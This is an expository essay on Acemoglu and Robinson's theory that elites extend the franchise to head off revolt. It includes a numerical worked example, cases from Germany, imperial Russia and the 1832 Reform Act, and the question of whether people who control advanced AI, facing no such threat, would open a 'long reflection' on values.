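# Reforms conceded under threat of revolt, and the case without a threat

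## The argument and the terms it uses

Ruling groups have sometimes given away part of their power while they still held it. The British Parliament extended the franchise, the legal right to vote, in 1832, 1867 and 1884, though no revolution had driven out its propertied members. In South Africa in the early 1990s, the white minority government agreed the terms of a general election with its opponents. This was a negotiated transition, a change to democracy by agreement between a regime and its opponents. Such episodes are hard to explain if groups in power act mostly in their own interest. Giving poor people the vote tends to raise taxes on the rich, and the rich of the time expected this. Lord Elcho, who fought the extension of the vote in the 1860s, said that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson quote him in *Why Did the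 West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and give figures that support his claim. British taxes took about 8 percent of the national product in 1867 and nearly 19 percent sixty years later, although a world war in between also pushed taxes up.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Payments alone would not have been enough, because poor people had reason to doubt that they would continue once the threat of revolt had passed. This is a commitment problem, which arises when a promise isn't believed because whoever makes it will later be free to break it and will gain by doing so. Extending the vote was more credible because a vote is harder to take back than a payment is to stop.

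Advanced AI may give decisive power to the few people who direct it. It may also leave ordinary people unable to frighten governments with strikes and riots, as they have in the past. If elites shared power because they feared revolt, it is unclear why people with nothing to fear would share it, or would let anyone else help decide what the future should be like.

### Power, threats and concessions

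An elite is the group that holds political power before a reform, such as the Junker landlords who dominated Prussia after 1848. A secure elite is one that could refuse a reform and expect to stay in power for the time being. The House of Commons was secure in this sense in the 1850s, when Lord John Russell tried several times to introduce reform. The historian Stephen Lee, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, writes that the House was largely hostile because it "saw no need for it". The definition includes "for the time being" because Parliament did pass a large reform in 1867, after an economic slump and a riot in Hyde Park.

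A concession is a transfer of income, rights or power that an elite makes because it expects to lose more by refusing. Bismarck's welfare programme in Germany was a concession of income. He meant it to reconcile workers to the state without giving them control of it. A reform that an elite grants out of conviction is not a concession. If such reforms counted as concessions, it would be true by definition that elites share power only under pressure, and the historical record could not test that claim.

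A threat is credible when the people making it can carry it out and would gain from doing so. In Sweden in November 1918, with the revolutions in Russia and Germany still recent, workers' protests for democracy grew until the Conservative party and the upper classes feared a revolution in Sweden too. Disorder alone is not a credible threat of revolution. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson judge that they posed no serious threat of revolution.

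De jure power comes from law and institutions, while de facto power comes from what a group can do, such as strike, riot or fight. The crowd in Hyde Park in July 1866 used de facto power. The Reform Act of 1867 gave de jure power to enough working men to make them the majority of voters in every urban constituency.

### The long reflection

In the AI case, the group in power is the controllers, the people who direct the most capable AI systems and so hold decisive power. They might give others a say over values, that is, over which kinds of life and society the future should contain. The best-known proposal for how humanity should settle such matters is the long reflection, a period in which people deliberate on their values before they make irreversible choices. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have done the most to promote it.

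Ord set out the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second part of a three-part strategy. Humanity would first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or some equally permanent ruin is low and stays low, according to *What is existential security?*, a post made up mainly of quotations from the book. The long reflection would come next, and then humanity would work to bring about whatever future the reflection recommends. Ord hopes for a "final answer" to the question of which future is best, but he also gives two fallbacks, in a passage that the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes. People should look for the true answer if moral questions have one, and otherwise for the answer on which they would converge under an ideal process of reflection. If some disputes survive all reasoning, people should look for the best conciliation between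 the remaining views, perhaps through a bargain that divides the galaxies among them. Ord guesses that all this would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life, and he too would allow many centuries for it. Other estimates are far longer. The entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists several, including one of "thousands or millions of years", and MacAskill himself spoke in 2018 of perhaps a million.

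MacAskill's reason for waiting is value lock-in, a point after which the values that steer civilisation stop changing. An artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be software that could copy itself exactly and would not age. If a ruler gave it fixed goals, those goals might outlast every rival. Robin Hanson (2022) doubts this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, pointing out that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. If Hanson is right, a closed decision by the controllers would do less lasting damage than MacAskill fears, though it could still govern several generations.

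Someone would have to start a long reflection and keep it going. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in episode *#72* of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that he was asking what humanity would do if it acted as a single agent. Humanity does not act that way, and Ord recognises the difficulty. For now, moral philosophers, authors and public intellectuals can discuss the ideal future in relative quiet. Once people realise that they could achieve their visions, he says, they may fight fiercely over them.

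MacAskill's version of the reflection needs enforced rules. Nobody should spread across the stars or lock in values while it lasts, because a single group that did so early could decide the outcome for everyone. He also suggests that international norms or laws might have to keep any one country from becoming too populous, so that no culture could conquer the rest. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, questions how anyone could enforce such a limit without atrocities. MacAskill accepts that a wholly laissez-faire approach would fail, since the ideologies with the most military power would suppress the others. People must therefore lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox.

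In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker objects that achieving a long reflection may take a world government or a hegemon, and that creating one is itself one of the irreversible decisions people were meant to consider during the reflection. Hanson fears that any central power strong enough to promote deliberation and restrain competition would also be strong enough to entrench its own values. Both objections show that a long reflection depends on the consent, and probably the initiative, of whoever holds decisive power. A treaty among many states might work as well as a single ruler, but each party would still have to choose not to do something it could do.

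The controllers could convene a reflection without opening it, by deliberating for centuries among themselves. Opening it means letting people outside the ruling group take part in reconsidering the values that guide the future. The original statements are open to challenge on this point. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, complains that the "we" of MacAskill's book presumes to act as humanity's legislator, at least in part, without authority or consent from the living. *Reading List Preview* raises a similar doubt about Ord's "we", and offers the Renaissance as a comparison, since it may have been the work of a band of artists and philosophers while most people had no part in it. It also raises the concern that people who have reflected at length may come to believe that anyone who still disagrees has not reflected enough, and may lose sympathy with them.

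MacAskill has since given more prominence to the question of who holds power. In a 2026 piece for Forethought, a research organisation, he treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", a state of society from which people can steer towards a very good future without yet knowing what it looks like. A summary of an interview from the same year, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, lists among the key questions how widely power should be spread and whether humans, AIs or future generations should have it. His model there is the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left many outcomes open. The delegates met in secret, however, which makes the convention an awkward model for openness.

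### The four premises

The case for expecting a closed future can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Secure elites share power mainly when a credible threat of revolt makes refusal costlier than sharing.
2. Advanced AI removes that threat.
3. Opening deliberation resembles sharing power closely enough for the history to apply.
4. No other motive is strong enough to make the controllers open deliberation.

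Conclusion: secure controllers will not open deliberation.

A secure elite can face a credible threat, because a government may be confident of putting down an uprising and still prefer to avoid the bloodshed, the expense and the chance of a worse uprising later. The historical premise therefore covers more cases than Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model, in which any revolution that the poor attempt succeeds.

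The premise about AI is that it could weaken people's de facto power. If machines do the work, strikers have nothing to withhold, and if machines also guard the streets, a crowd is much less likely to frighten anyone. People might keep the vote for some time after that, but it is unclear whether this de jure power would last with so little de facto power behind it.

The least familiar step in the argument is the comparison between deliberation and the franchise. An elite that lets poor people vote loses some control over taxes, and an elite that lets outsiders reconsider its values may lose control over much more. How much it loses depends on how much authority the deliberation has. The controllers would give up almost nothing by holding a worldwide consultation and ignoring the results, and this would hardly count as sharing power. They could lose whatever the participants decided to take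 if the results were binding. The history of the franchise is a better guide to binding deliberation than to non-binding deliberation.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that no other motive is strong enough. If that claim is true, AI does remove the threat of revolt, and controllers open deliberation only when they have a sufficient motive, then the conclusion follows without any appeal to the Reform Acts. The history serves as evidence for the claim about motives. If conscience, party advantage or concern for reputation seldom moved secure elites in the past, there is reason to expect little from the same motives in the controllers, but if such motives often sufficed, the argument loses its main support. Because the historical premise includes the word "mainly", it describes only a tendency among past elites. Even a strong tendency would only justify calling an open deliberation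 unlikely, which is a weaker conclusion than the "will not" above.

### Three claims about threats

Much of the disagreement over this argument comes from confusing three claims: that threats have caused reforms, that reforms require threats, and that an elite facing no threat will actively resist reform. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

A cause is sufficient if, in the circumstances, it is enough to bring about its effect, and necessary if the effect would not come about without it. Lightning is enough to burn down a dry barn, but barns also burn without lightning. In the same way, fear of revolution may have been enough to carry the Reform Act of 1832, while some other cause carried other reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson hold that the threat of revolution was the major factor in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, but they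 attribute the votes that British women gained in two steps by 1928 mostly to a change in society's attitude to women. They see no conflict between these explanations, because their theory is about reforms that take a good deal from the elite, and votes for women did little to redistribute income from rich to poor. This is why the comparison depends so much on how much those who open deliberation would give up.

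A threat of revolt can be a sufficient cause of concessions without being a sufficient cause of democracy. Nineteenth-century Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement, but its rulers responded by providing welfare while keeping real power from the voters.

The argument about AI depends on something close to the claim that reforms require threats. A long list of reforms that followed riots cannot establish this, however strong the evidence in each case, because it leaves out what happened in quiet times. Testing the claim requires cases in which an elite had little to fear. If elites in that position hardly ever shared power, threats would begin to look necessary, but a fair number of exceptions would show that they are not. In Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model, an unthreatened elite concedes nothing, but this does not settle the matter because the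 model assumes that the elite's members care only about their own after-tax income.

Even if no elite ever reforms without a threat, it would not follow that an unthreatened elite resists reform, because an elite with no reason to start a reform may also have no reason to stop one. Resistance needs its own motive, usually that the reform would take away something the elite wants to keep. Landowners who expected heavier taxes had such a motive. Controllers might have one too, if they care strongly about their values and expect a wide deliberation to overturn those values. But if they are indifferent, other people could begin the deliberation without them, as the philosophers and authors whom Ord mentions have already begun to discuss the ideal future. Indifferent controllers might never act on the results, but they would leave the discussion alone, and a later generation of controllers could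 take it up.

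## Why a temporary threat can produce permanent reform

A threat of revolt can pass within months, yet the voting rights it wins may last for generations. Acemoglu and Robinson explain this with a formal model, an imaginary society simple enough to calculate what a self-interested elite would do. In their model, the elite has to give lasting power because the threat is temporary. If poor people could expect to threaten revolt every year, they could also expect the elite to pay them every year and would have less need of the vote.

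### The players and the order of moves

The society has two groups, a poor majority and a rich elite that starts with all the political power. Everyone owns some capital, which stands for land, skills and machinery together. Each unit of capital yields A units of income per period in the market, or a smaller amount, B, at home, where the state cannot tax it. The state taxes all market income at the same rate and divides the revenue equally among everyone, so the tax moves income from rich to poor. Home production limits the tax rate, because at any rate above (A − B)/A people would earn more by working at home and the revenue would fall to nothing.

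In each period, revolt is feasible with probability q, regardless of what happened in the period before. A low q might describe a country whose poor are badly organised or scattered across the countryside. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, add that the threat is greatest when people give up little by revolting, as in a recession. The threat fades when the recession ends.

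A revolt always succeeds if the poor attempt it while it is feasible. They take all the capital, but the upheaval destroys some of it, leaving a fraction μ for them to share and nothing for the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson set μ at zero in quiet periods so that revolt would be pointless then.

Each period has four steps:

1. Everyone learns whether revolt is feasible.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it does not, it sets the tax rate itself.
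3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they do not, and they have the vote, they set the tax rate.
4. People put their capital to work and receive their incomes.

Once everyone can vote, the poor are the majority, and they choose the highest tax rate that people will pay. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back. But an elite that keeps power sets the tax rate again in every period. It may tax itself heavily while revolt is feasible, and will stop as soon as the danger is over. The poor know this, so they judge an offer by the income they expect over their whole future.

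### A worked example

Suppose 80 percent of people are poor, with 1 unit of capital each, and each rich person has 16. The average, H, is then 4. Let A be 1 and B be 0.8, which puts the highest workable tax at 20 percent. People value income one period ahead at 0.9 of income today (a discount factor, β, of 0.9), so a steady income of 1 per period is worth 10 today. Let μ be 0.28, so 28 percent of the capital survives a revolt.

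A poor person who never receives anything from the rich earns 1 per period, worth 10 over a lifetime. Under a 20 percent tax, that person pays 0.2 and receives 20 percent of the average income, or 0.8, for a gain of 0.6. A single transfer therefore raises the lifetime value to 10.6. Democracy provides the transfer every period, which raises the lifetime value to 16. After a revolt, the poor, who are 80 percent of the population, share 28 percent of the country's capital, so each has 1.4 per period, or 14 over a lifetime. The general formula for the value of revolt is μAH / λ(1 − β), where λ is the poor's share of the population.

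| Outcome | Lifetime value to a poor person | Lifetime value to a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| No concession | 10 | 160 |
| One transfer, then nothing | 10.6 | 157.6 |
| Revolt | 14 | 0 |
| Democracy | 16 | 136 |

If the rich paid each poor person 0.4 in every period forever, the poor would be as well off as after a revolt. This would take a tax of about 13 percent and leave each rich person with 144, more than they would have under democracy. The elite would gladly promise this, and the poor would gladly accept a slightly larger payment if they believed the promise. They do not believe it, because the rich could stop paying in the first quiet period and nobody could punish them. The elite can make the promise binding only by giving up the power to break it.

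The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) explains that reformers have a commitment problem too. (Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year's prize with Simon Johnson.) Reformers might offer to compensate an elite for stepping down peacefully, but they would have no reason to pay once it had done so. This helps explain why elites cling to power even when a reform would make the whole society richer.

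### Rare threats and frequent ones

The poor can expect transfers only when revolt is feasible. If the elite pays the maximum at every threat, the lifetime value to a poor person, counted from a period of threat, is 16 − 5.4(1 − q). When q is 1, the transfers never stop and are worth as much as democracy. When q is 0, the threat never returns, and the value falls to the 10.6 of a single transfer. The value reaches 14, the same as revolt, when q is about 0.63, a threshold Acemoglu and Robinson call q*.

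Above q*, the elite can keep the peace without giving up power. If q is 0.8, it needs to pay only 0.49 at each threat, less than the maximum of 0.6, and nothing in quiet periods. Below q*, even the largest transfers can't prevent a revolt. If q is 0.2, they are worth only 11.7, and the poor would rather revolt. The elite can then keep the peace only by extending the vote, which costs each rich person 24 out of 160, while a revolt would cost them everything.

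The poor win the vote when the threat of revolt is rare, transfers when it is frequent, and neither when there is no threat. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that this seems paradoxical, since one would expect a well-organised movement to win more than a disorganised one. In the example, the elite gives a population that often threatens revolt a lifetime value of 14, just enough to make revolt not worthwhile, while a population that rarely threatens it ends up with 16.

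The elite also concedes nothing when revolt would leave the poor worse off than they already are, which in the example happens if μ is below 0.2. If μ is above 0.32, the poor prefer revolt even to democracy, and no concession can stop them. In the model, the premise that AI removes the threat of revolt means that either q falls to zero or μ falls below the level at which the poor gain from revolt. If q is zero, the poor never get the vote, but even a very small q eventually brings it. With a q of 0.02, the elite can expect to rule undisturbed for about fifty periods before the first threat leads it to extend the vote.

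All this assumes that people care only about their incomes. In *Our Argument*, the second chapter of their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson support the assumption by quoting J. R. Stephens, a campaigner in the Chartist movement for the vote, who in 1839 called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". They accept that people also have ideological preferences about how a country should be governed, but argue that these don't change the conclusions unless they override everything else. In the example, democracy costs a rich person 15 percent of lifetime income, so an elite would extend the vote without a threat if its members were willing to pay roughly that much for a fairer society.

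In the main version of the model, the elite's reputation has no effect, because each side's choices depend only on present circumstances and not on past conduct. Acemoglu and Robinson also analyse a version without this restriction, in which an elite that broke its word would find it harder to buy peace later. Transfers then avert revolt at somewhat lower values of q, but below a certain threshold only extending the vote does.

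### Welfare before democracy in Germany

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of a frequent threat is Germany, where Bismarck answered a strong labour movement with welfare. The German elite conceded democracy later than the elites of Britain and France, even though those countries had no strong socialist parties at the time and their trade unions mattered little. Full democracy came to Germany only in 1919, after its armies had collapsed. In their view, the strength of the German labour movement made welfare believable, because workers could expect the state to keep paying as it would have to keep fearing them.

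The German case fits the model less neatly than this suggests. All German men over 25 had the right to vote after 1870, but landlords controlled the voting in rural areas, and parliament could neither appoint ministers nor discuss foreign policy. "The vote" in the model therefore has to mean control over taxes and spending, which the legal right to vote does not always bring.

The theory also has to explain why transfers stopped being enough in 1919, when the workers' movement had hardly become less of a threat. Revolt may have become more attractive. If q is 0.7 in the example, transfers are worth up to 14.4 and revolt is worth 14, so transfers can prevent revolt. If an army fell apart, a revolution would destroy less. If that raised μ from 0.28 to 0.30, revolt would be worth 15, and the elite would have to offer the vote.

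Acemoglu and Robinson emphasize inequality more. In a second version of the model, people can invest, but investment has a fixed cost that the poor cannot afford without help, so the gap between rich and poor widens in every quiet period. As it widens, the value of revolt rises faster than the value of transfers, and q* rises. In the worked example, if each rich person had 12 units of capital instead of 16, transfers would avert revolt at any q above 0.19. If each had 20, q would have to exceed 0.88. Transfers that prevent revolt in one generation may therefore fail in the next, and they suggest that this happened in Germany, with the First World War as the final shock.

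They think South Korea and Taiwan avoided this sequence for a long time. Both governments felt threatened by the communists in China, and around 1950 South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. In the model, a transfer large enough to let the poor invest for themselves stops inequality from growing, and the elite can then put off democracy, perhaps forever. These land reforms also suggest that concessions other than the vote can last. A farmer who owns a field doesn't depend on next year's transfer, although a government with an army can still take the field.

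### The correction and partial reform

In 2018, Acemoglu and Robinson corrected Proposition 1, which summed up their results. The worked example shows why the correction was needed. Under the original version, the elite extends the vote at the first threat whenever q is below q*. Suppose q is 0.5 and everyone expects the elite to do this. The elite could instead pay the maximum transfer now and leave the vote until the next threat. The poor would get 0.6 at once and could expect the vote in about two periods. Together these are worth about 15.5 to them, well above the 14 they would get from revolt, so they would accept and the elite would delay.

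The elite would have the same reason to delay at every later threat. Once the poor realised this, they would stop expecting the vote and would revolt, because the transfers alone would be worth only 13.3. The original threshold does not account for delay because it compares revolt with a future in which the vote never comes. Extending the vote immediately is stable only if the next threat is so remote that the poor will not wait for it, which in the example means a q below about 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.63, neither of the simple policies, always extending the vote or never extending it, is stable.

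A stable outcome does exist in this middle range if both sides can act unpredictably. When the elite faces a threat, it extends the vote about one time in three at a q of 0.3, but only about one time in thirteen at a q of 0.5. Otherwise it pays the maximum transfer. The poor nearly always accept the transfer, but they revolt often enough, between 1 and 3 percent of the time, to stop the elite from relying on transfers alone. As in the original result, the elite is less likely to extend the vote at any given threat when threats are more frequent, but the change is now gradual. Peaceful reform is also no longer certain, since a revolution may come first. The vote arrives soonest when q is about 0.15, after seven periods on average. If threats are rarer, the poor wait longer for the first one, and if they are more common, the elite is better able to put off the vote.

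The analysis is simpler when partial reform is possible. In the 2000 model the elite must extend the vote to everyone or to no one, because a reform that left the poor in a minority would not let them set taxes and so would commit the elite to nothing. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020), a comment on the correction, treats democratization as a matter of degree. An earlier study of imperial Russia by the same four researchers, *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2017), showed that when the elite can choose any level of representation, it grants less to a majority that threatens it more often.

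Suppose, in the example, that a partial reform guarantees the poor a fraction of the transfers they would vote themselves in a full democracy, and that the elite tops these up to the full amount whenever revolt is feasible. The smallest guarantee that prevents revolt is 59 percent of the full amount if q is 0.1, 47 percent if q is 0.3 and 26 percent if q is 0.5. It falls to zero at the old threshold of 0.63. The elite no longer gains from delay. The poor would wait for full democracy because it was better for them than revolt, but this partial reform is worth exactly as much to them as revolt, so they would revolt at once if offered any less.

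### A test in imperial Russia

Much of the evidence cited for the theory cannot test its claim about frequency. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary economic slumps and are more likely after mass mobilization. But Dower and colleagues point out that transfers, repression and most other things a frightened regime might do are also more likely after mass mobilization. Most rival theories also predict reform when excluded groups are better able to mobilize. To distinguish them from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, researchers have to test whether a regime under threat gives more or less representation to people who have threatened it often.

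Russia in 1864 is an unusually good test case. Three years after freeing the serfs, Tsar Alexander II created the zemstvo, an elected local assembly that could levy taxes and spend the money on schools, health care and other services. Landowners, urban property owners and peasant communes each elected a fixed number of members. The law set these numbers separately for each of 365 districts, giving peasants less than 30 percent of the seats in some and more than half in others. The reform was at least partly a response to the threat of revolt. As early as 1856 the Tsar had argued for abolishing serfdom by decree before the peasants rose up and abolished it themselves. Unrest among former serfs then rose sharply after the emancipation of 1861 disappointed their hopes of land.

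Dower and colleagues compared the peasants' share of seats with the frequency of peasant unrest between 1851 and 1863. Records of unrest are unreliable, and something else about a district might have affected both unrest and seats. The researchers therefore used only the variation in unrest that came from two older features of the districts, how common serfdom had been and how divided the population was by religion, both of which made unrest more likely. This method assumes that the features did not affect the allocation of seats other than through unrest. That assumption is open to question for serfdom, since nobles in former serf districts may have had more to lose from peasant assemblies and more influence over the law. Religious division, which picks out a largely different set of districts, gave broadly similar results, which eases this concern somewhat.

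Peasants received fewer seats where unrest had been more frequent, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts. Most other theories of reform predict the opposite.

A second test went against the theory. If representation works as a commitment, only people without it still need to frighten the authorities to get what they want. Unrest should therefore increase public spending more in districts that had no zemstvo. Dower and colleagues found instead that the relationship between unrest and the growth of rural schools, an important form of redistribution at the time, was more negative in those districts. They conclude that no existing model fits both results. Officials may have distrusted rebellious peasants and so given them fewer seats. That would explain the first result without any commitment problem, but would not by itself explain the second.

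The zemstvo also suggests that a minority of votes can bring lasting gains if the elite is divided. Peasants seldom had a majority, yet an earlier study by Nafziger, one of the four researchers, found higher spending on public services and heavier taxes on the nobility where peasants had more seats. Dower and colleagues think this is probably because peasants could form majorities with progressive nobles.

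### Stronger challengers and cheaper reforms

The political scientists Andrew Little and Jack Paine have examined why stronger challengers sometimes produce less reform. This is partly because a movement may be strong in different ways. It may often be able to revolt, which raises q, or its revolts may leave more to share, which raises μ. In the original model these have opposite effects. Starting from a q of 0.7 and a μ of 0.28, where the elite relies on transfers, a rise in μ to 0.30 forces it to extend the vote. A rise in q to 0.9 only makes its transfers more credible. Acemoglu and Robinson also note that revolt may never be quite hopeless, even in quiet periods. The elite must then make some transfers all the time, which also makes transfers credible and extending the vote unnecessary. Asking whether "pressure" leads to democracy is therefore too vague, because constant moderate pressure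 and occasional severe pressure can have different results.

In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), another political scientist, Carles Boix, models the rich as weighing the taxes they would pay under democracy against the cost of repression, an option that the elite in the 2000 model does not have. Equality lowers these taxes, because voters gain less by taxing people who are only slightly richer than they are. Mobile capital lowers them too, because voters foresee that owners would move their wealth abroad if taxes rose. As Dower and colleagues summarise Boix's account, greater mobilization among the poor makes democracy more likely, but only when inequality is fairly low.

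In the worked example, suppose that putting down the poor would cost each rich person 20 over a lifetime. When each rich person has 16 units of capital, democracy costs 24, so the elite represses the poor. When each has 12 units, democracy costs 17.6, so the elite concedes it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, the poor would have no reason to revolt if each rich person had fewer than about 10 units, so the elite would concede nothing, however little democracy would cost it.

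The two theories also differ on wealth that can escape taxation. Raising B from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the highest workable tax and with it the cost of democracy to the rich, which in Boix's terms makes reform easier. But it also reduces the value of democracy to the poor from 16 to 13. This is less than the 14 they would get from revolt, so extending the vote no longer prevents revolt. Capital that can leave the country has much the same effect, provided revolutionaries can still seize it. If the owners can move it out in time, revolt loses its value as well.

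Acemoglu and Robinson's own figures support their view that inequality pushes elites towards reform. In Britain the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871 and fell to 0.443 by 1901. Inequality also seems to have peaked shortly before or around the time of the main reforms in France, Germany and Sweden. They concede that nineteenth-century income data are not very reliable, and four countries are too few to settle the matter. Boix could also reply that high inequality delayed these reforms until repression had become too difficult.

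Boix's theory gives some support to the argument about secure elites, because it implies that even a weak threat may be enough to make an elite share power if it would lose very little by doing so. But the elite must also lose something by refusing. In his model, an elite that could suppress its opponents without losing anything would have no reason to accept even a small loss.

### Acting together, and keeping the vote

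Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model treats the poor as a single player. They argue that no poor person can enjoy the benefits of a revolution while leaving others to take the risks, because the revolutionaries can exclude anyone who stayed at home. This is plausible if the prize is land that the victors hand out plot by plot, but less so if it is the abolition of a tax, which benefits everyone. They also recognise that each person may stay at home because everyone else seems likely to, but they set this problem aside.

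Divisions among the poor would weaken them, and so would the possibility of failure, which the model excludes. If rebels who failed lost everything, a revolt worth 14 would need at least a 71 percent chance of success to be better than receiving no concession. Few uprisings can have looked that likely to succeed beforehand. However, difficulty in organising does not always make the vote less likely. A population that can act together only occasionally has a low q, and this is when the elite has to offer the vote, so such a population can win more than one that organises well.

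Like the poor, the elite may be divided. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, do not deny that latent violence helped to extend the vote in Britain, but they doubt that it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself. Their alternative explanation, as Dower and colleagues describe it, is a desire to undermine special interests. If some members of an elite would gain from a larger electorate, they may want reform even when nobody is threatening revolt. The 2000 model cannot produce this outcome, because every rich person in it has the same capital and therefore loses the same amount.

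The assumption that the elite cannot withdraw the vote is literally false. France disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but defend the assumption by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. Their theory does not need the vote to be completely secure. Suppose that in each period there is some chance that the poor lose the vote for good and receive no more transfers. In the example, they still do better under democracy than by revolting as long as this chance is below about one in eighteen. If a period is a year, the vote can therefore prevent revolt when people expect it to last for a couple of decades, but not when they expect the elite to cancel it once the threat has passed.

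People can also keep the vote and lose much of what it was supposed to bring. In later work Acemoglu and Robinson describe "captured democracy", in which elections continue but economic institutions still favour the elite. If the elite in the example held transfers to less than two-thirds of what voters would otherwise choose, democracy would be worth less to the poor than revolt. Offering the vote can therefore avert a revolution only if the poor expect to receive at least that share.

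## Fear of revolt and the British Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884

Unrest preceded each of Britain's three nineteenth-century Reform Acts, so they are among the most familiar evidence for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. But Britain also had riots that led to no reform, and some leading politicians wanted reform in years without riots. The records for 1832 are unusually detailed, which lets researchers compare places that had riots with places that didn't. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, listed how each member of Parliament (MP) voted, and newspapers reported thousands of disturbances.

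### The passage of the 1832 Act

The rules for electing the House of Commons had hardly changed in nearly two centuries. Dunwich, a medieval port on the Suffolk coast, had mostly disappeared under the sea, but its roughly 33 voters still elected two MPs, while Manchester and Birmingham had none. In many boroughs (towns with their own seats), a patron, usually a large landowner, in effect chose the MPs. The Tories, who had governed since 1807, defended this system. The Whigs, also led by aristocrats, had long favoured a limited reform that would give seats to the industrial cities and votes to men of moderate property. In November 1830 the Duke of Wellington's Tory government fell, and Earl Grey formed a Whig one.

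The economist Martin Osborne traces the progress of Grey's reform through Hansard. The main votes, as Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, gives them, were these:

| Date | House and bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1831 | Commons, first bill | Passed, 302 to 301 |
| 6 July 1831 | Commons, second bill | Passed, 367 to 231 |
| 7 October 1831 | Lords, second bill | Rejected by 41 votes |
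| 14 April 1832 | Lords, third bill | Passed, 184 to 175 |
| 4 June 1832 | Lords, third bill, final vote | Passed, 106 to 22 |

The first bill fell soon after its one-vote victory, when the government lost a vote on a detail and Grey asked the king to dissolve Parliament. The Whigs easily won the election that followed, which was close to a referendum on reform. When the Lords rejected the second bill in October, riots broke out. A crowd in Nottingham burned the castle, which belonged to a duke who opposed the bill, and rioters in Bristol controlled the centre of the city for most of a weekend.

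In May 1832 the Lords passed a Tory amendment that threatened the third bill. Grey asked King William IV to create enough new peers to outvote the opposition, and resigned when the king refused. Wellington tried and failed to form a government, while protests spread through the industrial towns of the Midlands and the North. The king then recalled Grey and promised to create the peers. Most Tory lords stayed away from the final vote, letting the bill pass so that they could keep their majority.

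The immediate threat that made the Lords give way was constitutional. Fear of revolt can explain their decision to give way only indirectly, if it helped stop Wellington from forming a government or helped change the king's mind.

### Who gained the vote

The 1832 Act gave the vote in the boroughs to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year, and in the counties to several groups of tenants, including those who paid £50 in rent. The electorate grew from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, according to *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015). The Act also abolished many of the smallest boroughs and gave their seats to industrial cities and to the counties.

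Most working men gained nothing from the 1832 Act, and some lost the vote. The political scientists Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, point out that the number of voters fell in a third of constituencies, because some boroughs had previously let poor men vote. A writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty people a sovereign each. The man pays the five who are strongest and need the money least, who represent the middle class, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away.

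The 1832 Act fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the vote goes to the people who might revolt, because the people who had done most of the rioting did not receive it. The model can still apply if the danger came from an alliance of classes. The writer in the *Guardian* thought it did, arguing that the middle and working classes had been demanding reform together and that the aristocracy would have had to concede everyone's rights if they had stayed united. On this account, the Act made revolt less likely to succeed by taking away the poor's most useful allies, rather than making revolt less attractive to the poor.

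### What Grey meant by "revolution"

To support their view, Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey as telling Parliament, when he introduced the bill in 1831, that nobody opposed annual parliaments, universal suffrage and the secret ballot more firmly than he did, and that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". They take this to mean that he was conceding a little to avoid an uprising.

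Osborne found that the quotation joins two separate statements. Grey spoke about revolution in the House of Lords on 22 November 1830, in his first speech as prime minister, before there was a bill. The remark about universal suffrage comes from the *Poor Man's Guardian* of 19 November 1831, which gives no place or date for it. A history textbook had printed the two a few sentences apart with a source for only one, and Acemoglu and Robinson apparently took the source to cover both. Lord John Russell, not Grey, introduced all three versions of the bill in the Commons.

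Osborne also argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misunderstand the phrase itself, which would matter more than these errors. He says Grey used "revolution" to mean a sweeping change to the constitution, such as universal suffrage, and hoped that a moderate reform would satisfy the public and make such a change unnecessary. In the same passage Grey said that people who rejected a moderate reform "expect revolution and not reform", which suggests that he was thinking of rival proposals. The *Guardian* also reported him saying that he wanted to end hopes of anything further.

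Other parts of the speech fit the older reading better. Grey wanted to satisfy the public without endangering the country's institutions by "sudden change and violent disturbance". He also said that public confidence in Parliament was essential to the country's safety. A revolution in Paris had overthrown the French king four months earlier, and rural riots in England were at their height, so most of the peers listening must have been thinking about unrest as well as electoral law.

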